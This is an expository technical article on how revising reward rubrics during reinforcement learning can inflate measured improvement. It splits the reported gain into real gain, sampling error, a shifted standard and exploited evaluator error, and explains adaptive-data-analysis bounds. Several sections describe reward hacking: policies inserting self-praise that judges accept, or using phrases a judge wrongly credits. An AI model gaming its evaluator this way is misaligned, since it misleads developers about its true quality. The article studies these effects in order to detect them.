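# Statistical validity of reward signals tuned on the outputs they judge

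## What happens when a reward is revised after its outputs have been read?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by giving each of its outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and updating the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics or code, a program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. No such program exists for medical advice or short stories, so developers often have a second language model score these against a written list of requirements. These lists are easy to edit, and developers do edit them during training, after reading the model's outputs. Whether the score still measures progress after such edits is partly a statistical question. The theory of adaptive data analysis, which studies what goes wrong when earlier answers from a data set shape later questions about it, covers some of the ways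 the score can be misleading.

### The loop and its notation

The *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a prompt. The *evaluator* is whatever turns an output into a score. It may be a test program, a *reward model* (a neural network trained on human verdicts to predict which outputs people prefer), or a *rubric* used with a *judge*. A rubric is a weighted list of requirements, each called a *criterion*, and the judge is a language model that decides whether an output meets each one.

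One round of the loop goes like this:

1. Developers draw prompts x from a population D, such as all the questions that users might put to a medical assistant.
2. The policy π_t answers each prompt with an output y, usually several times over.
3. The evaluator r_t gives each output a score r_t(x, y).
4. Training changes the policy so that its scores rise, which yields π_{t+1}.
5. A person or a language model reads some of the outputs and finds something that the scores missed or got wrong.
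6. That reader revises the evaluator, which yields r_{t+1}, and training resumes.

The subscript t counts rounds, which can be as short as a single training step. A *revision* is any change someone makes to the evaluator after inspecting the policy's outputs, including adding a criterion or changing the weight of an existing one.

Developers can compute only the average score on the prompts they have. This sample mean is Ŝ(r, π) = (1/n) Σ r(x_i, y_i), where each y_i comes from the policy π. It estimates the population mean S(r, π), the average score over all prompts in D and all the outputs that π might give. Developers want a third quantity, the intended quality V(π), which is how good the policy's outputs are by the standard the developers care about. V(π) does not depend on r, so rewriting a rubric while keeping the policy fixed can change both means by any amount but leaves the intended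 quality unchanged.

A *reused set* is a finite set of prompts or human verdicts that people or programs consult more than once while the policy or the evaluator is changing. A *held-out set* is used only to check results, never for training or revision. *Fresh data* are new draws from the same population and have not influenced any earlier decision.

### One system, step by step

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that revises the reward at every training step. The experiments started from prompts with human-written rubrics: 1,500 everyday requests with about ten criteria each, and 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics with about eighteen each. The policy was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

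At each step, the system draws a batch of prompts and, for each one, samples eight outputs from the current policy and eight from a control policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step. It passes the outputs in pairs, along with the prompt and the existing rubric, to another language model, the extractor (OpenAI's o3-mini). The extractor is told to list differences between the two outputs that the rubric does not yet cover and turn them into weighted criteria. Each new criterion must be based on something in one of the two outputs, not on the extractor's own knowledge. A further call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge (GPT-4.1-mini) then marks each output against the old and new criteria together. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, including any negative weights, divided by the sum of all the positive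 weights.

Rezaei and colleagues illustrate the effect of revising a rubric with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, so both score 9/9. One also makes the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. If the extractor then proposes a criterion worth 3 points for stating that the reaction is specific, the better answer scores 12/12 and the other drops to 9/12, although neither answer has changed.

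In the last stage, the policy update, OnlineRubrics uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares outputs only with other outputs for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The update therefore depends on how scores differ within a group, not on their average level.

There is also a formal argument for adding criteria. Let the true worth of an output be U = w_in · f_in + w_out · f_out, where the f's record with ones and zeros which criteria the output meets, the w's hold the weights, "in" marks the criteria in the rubric and "out" those that matter but that nobody has written down. Training on the rubric alone follows an update direction g_R, when the ideal direction would be g_U. The two differ by at most

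‖g_U − g_R‖ ≤ √(𝔼‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²) · ‖w_out‖₁

The square root in the bound measures how sharply the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the other factor is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion reduces that total and tightens the bound, provided that every added criterion belongs to the true list and carries its true weight. The bound does not cover cases where the extractor turns an irrelevant difference into a criterion, because the reward then includes something that U does not contain.

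In this design, the judge scores outputs using criteria drawn from those same outputs. Rezaei and colleagues evaluated the policy on separate prompts (487 everyday, 332 expert) whose rubrics contain only the original human-written criteria, so revising the reward could not change the evaluation criteria. This kind of comparison can provide evidence on whether revised rewards give better policies. They scored the policy on these prompts ten times in each of three passes through the training data. Those thirty evaluations do no harm if they are used only to plot a curve, but if someone uses them to choose a stopping point or a setting, the prompts are no longer held out from tuning.

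### Other designs

OnlineRubrics only adds criteria, whereas the reviser in AMARIS, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), may also delete, reword, merge, split or reweight them. The reviser is a separate language model that uses a stored memory of the whole run, including diagnoses of individual outputs, summaries of each step and records of its own past edits. At every step it revises a rubric shared by all prompts, and it revises a prompt's own rubric whenever that prompt appears again. Revision runs alongside training, so the rubric in use may be one version behind.

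*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the reviser as well as the policy. The rubric generator and the policy share one model, and both update within each step. The generator earns reward when its rubrics spread out the scores of the policy's outputs, when its criteria differ from one another, when they resemble a rubric written beforehand, and when the policy can use them to improve its answers as scored by that earlier rubric. One variant omits the earlier rubric, so the fixed judge is the only thing outside the loop that keeps the standard from shifting.

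In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a generator writes a new rubric for each set of sampled answers, and the generator and policy are trained in turns, with one fixed while the other trains. Part of the generator's reward is the weighted average of v(1 − v), where v is the share of outputs that meet a criterion. This is largest when a criterion splits the outputs in half. According to the paper, swapping every "yes" for "no" would reverse the ranking but leave this reward unchanged, so the reward can't ensure that the rubric ranks good outputs above bad ones. The generator therefore also has to reproduce the order of a set of already ranked answers. A model trained with this design answers all the AI queries in WeChat Search, tens of millions a day.

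### Why developers revise

Much of the pressure to revise a reward comes from comparing each output's score with its group's mean. If every output in a group meets a criterion, or none does, the criterion adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the mean removes it. The policy then learns nothing from that criterion at that step.

Rubric criteria often give the same result for every output in a group. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of outputs on 1,300 prompts from two models before any rubric training, and had a judge mark every criterion on every output. Depending on the model and the data set, 17–26% of the criteria were met by every output in the group and 20–33% were met by none. Only about half of the criteria could therefore give the policy a training signal. Roughly half of the criteria with the highest human weights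 also failed to distinguish between outputs.

Those figures describe models at the start of training. *RuACT* (2026) reports figures from during training for a 4-billion-parameter model learning to answer medical questions. Over 122,768 observations of a criterion on a prompt, all outputs met the criterion in 35.69% of cases and none did in 25.19%. The total, 61%, is larger than in the earlier paper, but the comparison doesn't show that training raised it, because the total stayed between about 59% and 61% at every checkpoint reported and the two papers differ in their models, prompts and judges.

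*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) gives a more direct sign that rubrics stop distinguishing between outputs over time. It looked at groups where every output received the same total score. This was almost always because every output now met every criterion, rather than because the rubric rejected them all.

A criterion that doesn't currently distinguish between outputs can still be a good one, and there are alternatives to replacing it. Tyagi and colleagues keep the criteria and their human weights as the measure of success, but during training they shift weight towards the criteria that currently distinguish the outputs. Even when no output meets a criterion, the model is often able to meet it. In a test on 100 such cases, *RuACT* found that the untrained model met the criterion 1.13% of the time when prompted normally and 91.25% of the time when the prompt stated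 the criterion. This is a reason to keep the criterion and teach the model to meet it unprompted.

The other reason to revise a reward is that some faults only show up in real outputs. Rezaei and colleagues cite self-praise, which an earlier project on rubric training had noticed. Policies began to insert sentences claiming that the advice that came next was the most relevant, and judges often accepted these claims. People who write rubrics in advance mostly describe what a good answer contains, and they have little reason to write a criterion against a behavior that no model has yet shown.

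### Criteria drift

A user study gives some reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that a revised rubric better describes a standard that was fixed all along. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. They watched nine industry practitioners use it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. The participants worked with 100 outputs from a model that had to pick out up to three well-known entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. They chose criteria, marked outputs good or bad, and looked at how well the automatic checks agreed with their marks.

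Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also showed them what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people, for instance, began by failing any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Participants who graded outputs before choosing any criteria still refined their criteria later, and some participants went back to change earlier grades.

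The study had nine participants, one main task and a single session per person, so it shows that drift happens but gives little indication of how much to expect. It also did not test whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones. In the proper-noun case, the strict rule may have been a mistake that real examples exposed, or the graders may have become used to the model's outputs and relaxed their standards. Either way, the pass rate rises for the same outputs.

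Later work mostly accepts drift and designs around it. *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent, and *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives criteria from the outputs instead of asking for them at the start. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) extends the concern to automated revision. When models revise a rubric that grades their own family, the rubric can take on that family's standard, even if no model is being trained against it.

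Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tried to measure drift by asking 63 researchers to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that stayed the same. Between the two occasions, the team tuned the system that selected the AI ideas to match the first ratings. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44. After the team subtracted each researcher's own shift on the unchanged idea, the estimated change was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

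That interval is consistent with either a real improvement or none, and the 0.44 is not statistically distinguishable from zero (its interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01). So the study does not prove that standards rose or fell. But unlike most training loops, it included an item that stayed the same while everything else changed, and without that item Zhang and colleagues would have had only the 0.29.

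A developer who revises a reward after reading its outputs is usually comparing Ŝ(r_t, π_t) with Ŝ(r_{t+1}, π_{t+1}). Both the policy and the evaluator changed between the two scores, often in response to the same prompts. The developer wants to know whether a rise in the score means that V(π_{t+1}) is greater than V(π_t), but neither score measures V.

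## In what ways can a measured improvement be false?

A developer starts with evaluator r_0 and policy π_0 and, after T rounds of training and revision, has r_T and π_T. The reported gain is Ŝ(r_T, π_T) − Ŝ(r_0, π_0). Adding and subtracting the population means and the intended quality splits that gain exactly into four parts, only one of which is an improvement in the policy.

### An exact split

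- The *real gain* is V(π_T) − V(π_0).
- The *change in sampling error* is [Ŝ(r_T, π_T) − S(r_T, π_T)] − [Ŝ(r_0, π_0) − S(r_0, π_0)]. On a reused set, each bracket is the *inflation* of the score.
- The *change of standard* is S(r_T, π_T) − S(r_0, π_T), which is how much the revisions alone add to the final policy's score.
- The *exploited evaluator error* is [S(r_0, π_T) − V(π_T)] − [S(r_0, π_0) − V(π_0)], which is how much more the original evaluator overrates the final policy than it overrated the first one.

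In the sum of these expressions, V(π_T), V(π_0), S(r_T, π_T), S(r_0, π_T) and S(r_0, π_0) cancel, leaving Ŝ(r_T, π_T) − Ŝ(r_0, π_0).

The subtraction is meaningful only if V is on the same scale as the score, for instance because people mark outputs from 0 to 1 as the evaluator does. The name "exploited evaluator error" describes the worst case, but the expression measures any change in the gap between the original evaluator's score and the intended quality. It is negative when the policy improves in ways that r_0 does not reward.

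Here is an invented example, in which the reported score rises from 0.50 to 0.78:

| Quantity | Start (π_0) | End (π_T) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported score Ŝ, current evaluator | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Population mean S, current evaluator | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Population mean S, original evaluator r_0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Intended quality V | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The policy's real gain is 0.53 − 0.45 = 0.08, less than a third of the reported 0.28. Sampling error adds 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06, since there was none at the start. The change of standard adds another 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06. The original evaluator overrated the policy by 0.05 at the start and by 0.13 at the end, so exploited evaluator error adds the remaining 0.08.

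### What each test removes

If the developer scores π_T with r_T on fresh prompts, the estimate falls from 0.78 to about 0.72 and the sampling error disappears. The other false gains remain because the judge still applies the same revised criteria, and a policy that has learned a phrase the judge wrongly credits will use it on new prompts too.

Scoring π_T with a saved copy of r_0, again on fresh prompts, lowers the estimate to 0.66 and removes the effect of the change in scoring standard. Half of the remaining 0.16 gain is real improvement, and the other half comes from exploiting errors in r_0. Scores from r_0 cannot separate the two. Separating them requires people who took no part in the revisions to judge outputs from both policies without knowing which policy produced each output.

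### Scoring every policy with every evaluator

Scoring a later policy with a saved evaluator is one case of *cross-scoring*. The developer saves the policy and the evaluator from each round, then scores every saved policy with every saved evaluator on the same fresh prompts. In a table with one row per evaluator and one column per policy, scores differ along a row because the policy changed and down a column because the evaluator was revised. An ordinary training curve plots the diagonal, where both change at once.

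*Habitats* (2026), a method for evolving a population of reward functions, computes such a table at every generation to select policies. A policy survives only if it outscores all the others under its own reward and also beats a random policy. The same table can be used to audit a single training run.

The table also exposes an arbitrary choice in the split. The definitions above use r_0 as the reference, so the change of standard is the effect of the revisions on π_T. A developer could equally use r_T as the reference and measure the effect on π_0. Suppose that in the invented example the revised evaluator gives the original policy 0.47:

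| | π_0 | π_T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S under r_0 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| S under r_T | 0.47 | 0.72 |

With r_T as the reference, the change of standard is 0.47 − 0.50 = −0.03, and the exploited evaluator error is (0.72 − 0.53) − (0.47 − 0.45) = 0.17. They still sum to 0.14, but the revisions now appear to have made the standard slightly stricter, and exploitation appears twice as large. The results differ because the revisions raised the final policy's score and lowered the original policy's. They would agree if the revisions had moved both scores by the same amount. Neither reference is right in general, so a careful report gives both sets of results. The choice of reference doesn't affect the real gain or the sampling error.

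*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small table of this kind from a real training run. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write video scripts. Whenever all eight scripts for a prompt earned full marks on a criterion, a language model could replace that criterion with one aimed at a flaw in some of the scripts. To check the replacements, the team took 940 revisions from the first pass through the data and sampled new scripts at the end of that pass and again at the end of training. The training judge then scored the new scripts on both the old and the new criteria.

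| Mean score on | End of first pass | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old criteria | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| New criteria | 0.906 | 0.931 |

The policy's score rose by 0.014 under the old criteria and by 0.025 under the new ones. Switching to the new criteria lowered the final policy's score by 0.026 and the earlier policy's by 0.037. Scoring the earlier policy with the old criteria and the final policy with the new ones would have shown a fall from 0.943 to 0.931, even though the policy had improved under both sets. A change of criteria can therefore hide a real improvement as well as create a false one. The table is limited evidence because the scripts were new but the prompts came from the training set, and because the scores cover only the criteria that changed, not whole rubrics.

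Some systems avoid mixing standards by discarding old scores. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) search for better AI agents while improving the evaluators that grade them. They freeze the evaluator for a stretch of the search and replace it only if a challenger does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers or human labels. When they replace it, they erase every score that depended on the old evaluator, because keeping or rescaling those scores would mix two standards. The leading agent's score can therefore change with the evaluator even if the agent has not changed. For tasks with no such fixed examples, such as writing a scientific paper, they pick a best agent only within each stretch, then compare the winners using outside judges that stay the same.

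### When the judge changes and the rubric does not

Freezing an evaluator requires fixing both the rubric and the judge model. Another company often hosts and updates the judge, and a new version can interpret the same rubric differently.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same pool of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 was also more lenient on average than version 3.1. More importantly, it gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top-ranked 30% were replaced by others. Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 on specially constructed examples, but the difference on the main pool was small enough to be chance.

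Tuning a reward signal can shift all its scores equally, change how it ranks the outputs, or make it less able to tell them apart. The distinction matters for training as well as reporting, because an equal shift leaves a GRPO update unchanged, whereas a change in ranking pushes the policy towards different outputs and a loss of resolution leaves it little to learn from. The change of standard defined above is a difference between averages, so it can be near zero even when the ranking has changed completely. Cross-scoring should therefore keep the individual scores.

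We also can't assume which way a judge will change when it is updated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to hosted judges that mark essays. Every update changed how severely the judge marked. A measure of scoring agreement rose when Claude Sonnet went from version 4 to 4.5, then fell with 4.6.

A team that can't keep an old judge running can still detect that the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of outputs that people labelled before monitoring began. Because the outputs and labels stay the same, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected a change of judge in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. When Li instead made the scoring prompt stricter, which also triggered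 the alarm for changes in the system, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

### Correction or a moved target?

A positive change of standard isn't always a false gain, because the revised rubric may measure a real improvement that the original missed. Suppose the policy learns to give evidence for its claims, which raises V from 0.45 to 0.53. The original rubric has no criterion for evidence, so S(r_0, π) stays at 0.50. The developer notices and adds one, and the final policy scores 0.58. By the definitions above, the change of standard is 0.08 and the exploited evaluator error is (0.50 − 0.53) − (0.50 − 0.45) = −0.08. These cancel, so the reported gain of 0.08 equals the increase in V.

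Correcting a criterion can also lower a score, as in an example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). A patient asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region, and a good answer should ask where the patient lives. If the criterion reads "considers the patient's location", an answer that only notes regional differences can pass. Changing "considers" to "asks for" lowers that answer's score and brings the criterion closer to what its author meant.

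A higher score after a rubric revision may instead mean that the rubric has moved toward the policy's existing behavior. Fan and Yoon warn that revising a rubric from the policy's responses "risks drifting toward what the policy already does". *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a related danger for a single model that both writes rubrics and solves tasks. If the same task reward trained both abilities, they could adapt to each other, "inflating rubric scores without improving actual quality". The method therefore trains rubric writing on verified outcomes. Both passages explain a design choice, and neither paper measured how often such drift occurs.

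A false improvement could occur without anyone intending it. Suppose every answer in a batch omits a warning about dosage. Every answer then fails the criterion that requires the warning, so the criterion gives the policy nothing to learn from and looks like a candidate for deletion. Deleting it raises the score, even though the answers still omit the warning. A reviser who looks only for differences between the policy's outputs will also miss any fault that they all share.

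A developer can't tell from the direction of the score change which reading is right. Tian and colleagues' replacement criteria gave an average of 0.82 to scripts that had all earned full marks on the old criteria. The new standard is stricter, but a strict criterion can still test something irrelevant. Separating outputs well isn't enough either, given the reversal problem described in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*. The rubric generator in that system never receives the ranked answers used to check it, so it can't write criteria to fit them.

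More precise wording is weak evidence that a rubric has improved. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, the share of criteria that stated a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0% between steps 50 and 700. A judge can check such criteria more easily, but the stated value may be wrong.

Better evidence comes from the outputs on which the old and new criteria disagree. For a criterion with a pass or fail verdict, let d be the share of outputs whose verdict the revision changes, and p the share of those on which independent people side with the new version. Exactly one version is right about each disputed output, so the revision changes the criterion's accuracy by

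d · p − d · (1 − p) = d(2p − 1)

If a revision changes 12% of the verdicts and people prefer the new verdict in three quarters of those cases, accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If they prefer it in fewer than half, the revision has made the criterion worse, even if the score rose. People need to read only the outputs whose verdicts changed. Some of those outputs should come from earlier policies or other models, because a criterion fitted to one policy's outputs may be accurate only on them.

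Fan and Yoon build a version of this check into training. A model may clarify the wording of a criterion but not change what the initial rubric requires. The new wording takes effect only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out responses by more than a set margin and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged. Even with these conditions, the method revised 45.2% of 10,448 criteria for medical conversations.

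Fan and Yoon also retrained a model using only the final rubric. Its accuracy on a hard set of medical conversations was 9.04%, barely above the 8.83% of the model before training. Ordinary training on the initial rubric reached 10.56%, and the full method reached 13.02%. They suggest that the revisions suited the errors the policy was making at each stage. If the revisions had simply produced a better description of a good answer, the final rubric should have trained a new policy at least as well as the initial one did. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

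Another approach is to train with and without the revision. Tian and colleagues also tested rubrics shared by all the prompts for one type of video. Starting from the same checkpoint, they trained one branch under the original rubric and another under the revised one for 20 steps each, and scored both on twelve fixed metrics. The revised branch was ahead by 0.12 points out of 100 after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. For the main method, which revises each prompt's rubric, they also ran a blind human comparison on 60 pairs of scripts. People preferred the policy trained with revisions in 38 pairs and the one trained on a fixed rubric in 13, with no clear winner in nine.

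The human comparison is stronger evidence than the twelve metrics, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the revisions and scored those metrics. Both comparisons show that revising the rubric helped train a better policy, but a rubric could do that even if its own score were not an accurate measure of quality.

### Clarifying a rubric without human verdicts

Human verdicts are expensive, so agreement among several judges might be used instead. If judges disagree about a criterion, it may be ambiguous, and if they agree after someone rewrites it, the rewrite may have fixed it. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea on existing outputs, so only the rubric changed.

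Han and Kim used three collections with human labels: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat dialogues (USR). Five judges from three companies scored the outputs. Han and Kim first split the rubrics into 75 small clauses and, on a development set, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. A language model then rewrote 23 of these, using the disputed examples and the judges' explanations. As a control, the same model rewrote 23 clauses drawn at random from the rest. Han and Kim kept the human labels for the evaluation items sealed until the rubrics, judges and analysis plan were final.

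| | Change in agreement among judges (α) | Change in agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat dialogues | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Brackets show 95% intervals. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The collections use different measures of agreement with people, so values in the last column cannot be compared across rows.

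On the news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses clearly made the judges agree more with one another, raising α by 0.074 more than rewriting random clauses did. Agreement with the expert ratings did not detectably change. On the other collections, neither kind of agreement met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance, and the fall on medical conversations was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On all three collections, agreement with people was lower after editing the contested clauses than after editing random ones, but the interval for each difference includes zero.

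The likely explanation is that an ambiguous clause has several readings, and a rewrite that picks one will bring the judges together whether or not people had that reading in mind. The experiment doesn't prove that such rewrites never help. Han and Kim didn't test for equivalence, only five of 34 medical criteria changed, and three of the five judges belonged to the same model family as the editor. They advise using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then settling the meaning with a small set of human labels or the original annotator instructions.

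Other edits have brought judges' scores closer to people's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three example essays with high, medium and low human scores to rubrics for marking essays. For word choice in one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human marks rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same edits lowered Llama-3.1-70B's correlation from 0.547 to 0.507. The example essays put human scores into the rubric, which Han and Kim's procedure avoided by design, and this may be why the results differ. Because the same edits can affect two models in opposite ways, a developer has to check an edit with the judge that will use it.

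### Human standards move too

All of these checks treat human verdicts as a fixed standard. Criteria drift is one reason to doubt that, and there is now evidence on a much larger scale from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base average of 17.1%. Among fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

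Harder questions could produce the same trend, and the data contain no prompt text. But the rise persisted after Chen and colleagues controlled for labels of prompt difficulty, and it also appeared when they followed the same voter on the same pair of models. Relative judgments were steadier, with the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showing no trend in 2024.

A developer estimating V(π_T) − V(π_0) therefore cannot directly compare last year's ratings of the old policy with this year's ratings of the new one. If people have become harder to please, the comparison will tend to understate the real gain. It is safer to have the same people judge old and new outputs side by side, without knowing which is which. If only absolute ratings from different periods exist, the developer can use ratings of unchanged reference outputs to correct for much of the drift. When Chen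 and colleagues estimated each month's shift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average upward trend for a model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

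## Why does reusing the same data mislead when each question depends on earlier answers?

In the invented example, sampling error accounted for 0.06 of the reported gain. Any average over a finite set is a little off, and a single score is about as likely to be too low as too high. The error becomes a systematic overestimate when the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to measure next on the same prompts.

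### A score is a statistical query

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) sets up the problem in terms of *statistical queries*. A statistical query is a request for the population mean 𝔼φ(x), where φ is a chosen function that gives every data point x a value between 0 and 1, and x is drawn from the population distribution D. The answer could be, for example, the share of users who ask about medication or the accuracy of a classifier.

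A reward evaluation has the same form. Let φ_t(x) be the expected score that r_t gives to the output of π_t on prompt x, rescaled if necessary to lie between 0 and 1. The mean of φ_t over the population is S(r_t, π_t), and the developer estimates it with the sample mean Ŝ(r_t, π_t). Training involves many more such queries, since a policy update is computed from averages over prompts. Hardt and Ullman (2014) point out in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* that almost all natural machine learning algorithms can be rewritten as a sequence of statistical queries.

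An *adaptive query* is one chosen based on earlier answers from the same data set. Both π_{t+1} and r_{t+1} depend on how outputs scored in round t, so φ_{t+1} is adaptive whenever round t+1 reuses the same prompts.

### Questions fixed in advance

Suppose first that the developer writes down k functions before seeing any data. For each one, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average over n independent draws misses the population mean by more than ε. That chance is at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance of missing on at least one of the k functions is no more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which gives 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

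ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

so the error grows like √(log k / n). With 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 4.3 percentage points for one question, 6.8 for 250 and 9.4 for a million.

Adaptivity does limited harm when the list of possible questions is short and fixed. Suppose a developer has twenty written criteria and only decides which to keep. There are 2²⁰ possible rubrics, about a million. For a fixed policy, the 9.4-point bound covers all of them at once, so it holds for whichever rubric the developer chooses, after any amount of trial and error. There is no such list when a language model can write new criteria at every step.

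### The step that fails

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function that does not depend on the sample. Only then are φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) independent draws with mean 𝔼φ(x). Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write an adaptive question as

φ_t = A(φ_1, a_1, …, φ_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

where the a's are the earlier answers and A is whatever procedure picks the next question. The answers depend on the sample, so φ_t does too. If the developer kept what scored well on these n prompts, some of it scored well by luck, and measuring it again on the same prompts counts the luck again.

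We can still apply the union bound if we count every question that the developer might have reached. If each of n data points gets a pass or a fail, every answer takes one of n + 1 values, so the t-th question can have up to (n + 1)^(t−1) versions. The logarithm of that number is proportional to t, so the error bound for k questions becomes roughly √(k log n / n). For 250 questions on 1,000 prompts, the bound is 93 percentage points, which is too large to be useful. We still need an example to show that large errors actually occur, because a loose bound shows only that this proof fails.

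### A rubric made of coin tosses

A developer has 1,000 outputs, each with a human verdict of pass or fail, and wants a rubric that reproduces the verdicts. A language model proposes 250 criteria. None of them has anything to do with quality (think of "the answer has an even number of words"), and each is met by a random half of the outputs, independently of the verdicts and of the other criteria. The true agreement of every criterion with human verdicts is therefore 50%. The developer proceeds as follows:

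1. Measure how often each criterion agrees with the 1,000 verdicts.
2. Reverse every criterion that agrees less than half the time, for instance by giving it a negative weight.
3. Give all 250 equal influence, and pass an output if the majority favors it, tossing a coin for ties.
4. Measure how often this combined rubric agrees with the same 1,000 verdicts.

In the first step, the criteria's agreement rates vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 points. The best single criterion agrees with 54 to 55% of the verdicts. In the last step, the combined rubric agrees with about 65.5% of those verdicts, but with only 50% of fresh ones.

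To see where 65.5% comes from, let z_ij be 1 if criterion j agrees with verdict i, and −1 if it does not. Every z_ij is a fair coin toss, so criterion j's total over the n verdicts has mean 0 and standard deviation √n. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 standard deviations, so a typical total is 0.80√n away from zero. The reversals in step 2 make all the totals positive, and the average z_ij is then 0.80√n / n = 0.80/√n. With 1,000 verdicts this is 0.025, so a typical criterion now agrees with 51.3% of them.

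Now fix one verdict and add up the k votes on it. They are independent, because the criteria are, so the sum has mean 0.80·k/√n and a standard deviation very close to √k. The majority is right when the sum is positive. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

expected agreement ≈ Φ( 0.80·√(k/n) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For k = 250 and n = 1,000, this is Φ(0.40) = 0.655.

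| Worthless criteria tried (k), with n = 1,000 | Best single criterion | Majority vote | Either one on fresh verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 250 | 54.5% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 55.7% | 94.5% | 50% |

Picking the best criterion from a longer list adds very little error, because the error grows only with √(log k) for k criteria. The vote's error is much larger because it adds up the luck from every criterion. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the 250-criterion rubric would run from about 62.6% to 68.4%, and the result is ten standard errors above chance. The usual statistics don't reveal the problem because they assume the rubric was written before the verdicts were collected.

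Blum and Hardt devised this attack for machine learning competitions, in which entrants submit guesses at hidden labels and see a score. They discard the below-average guesses instead of reversing them, and their version would give about 61% in the rubric example. In a closely related example from Dwork and colleagues, which does use reversal, an analyst checks the sign of each of d meaningless attributes, adds them up with those signs, and finds an apparent effect of 0.80·√(d/n) where the true effect is zero.

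Blum and Hardt also ran the attack, using 4,000 labels for the public score and another 8,000 as a check. The predictor's public score improved strongly, but it did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Reporting scores less precisely is a weak defense. They proved that the attack still produces a bias of order √(k/n) even if every reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 verdicts.

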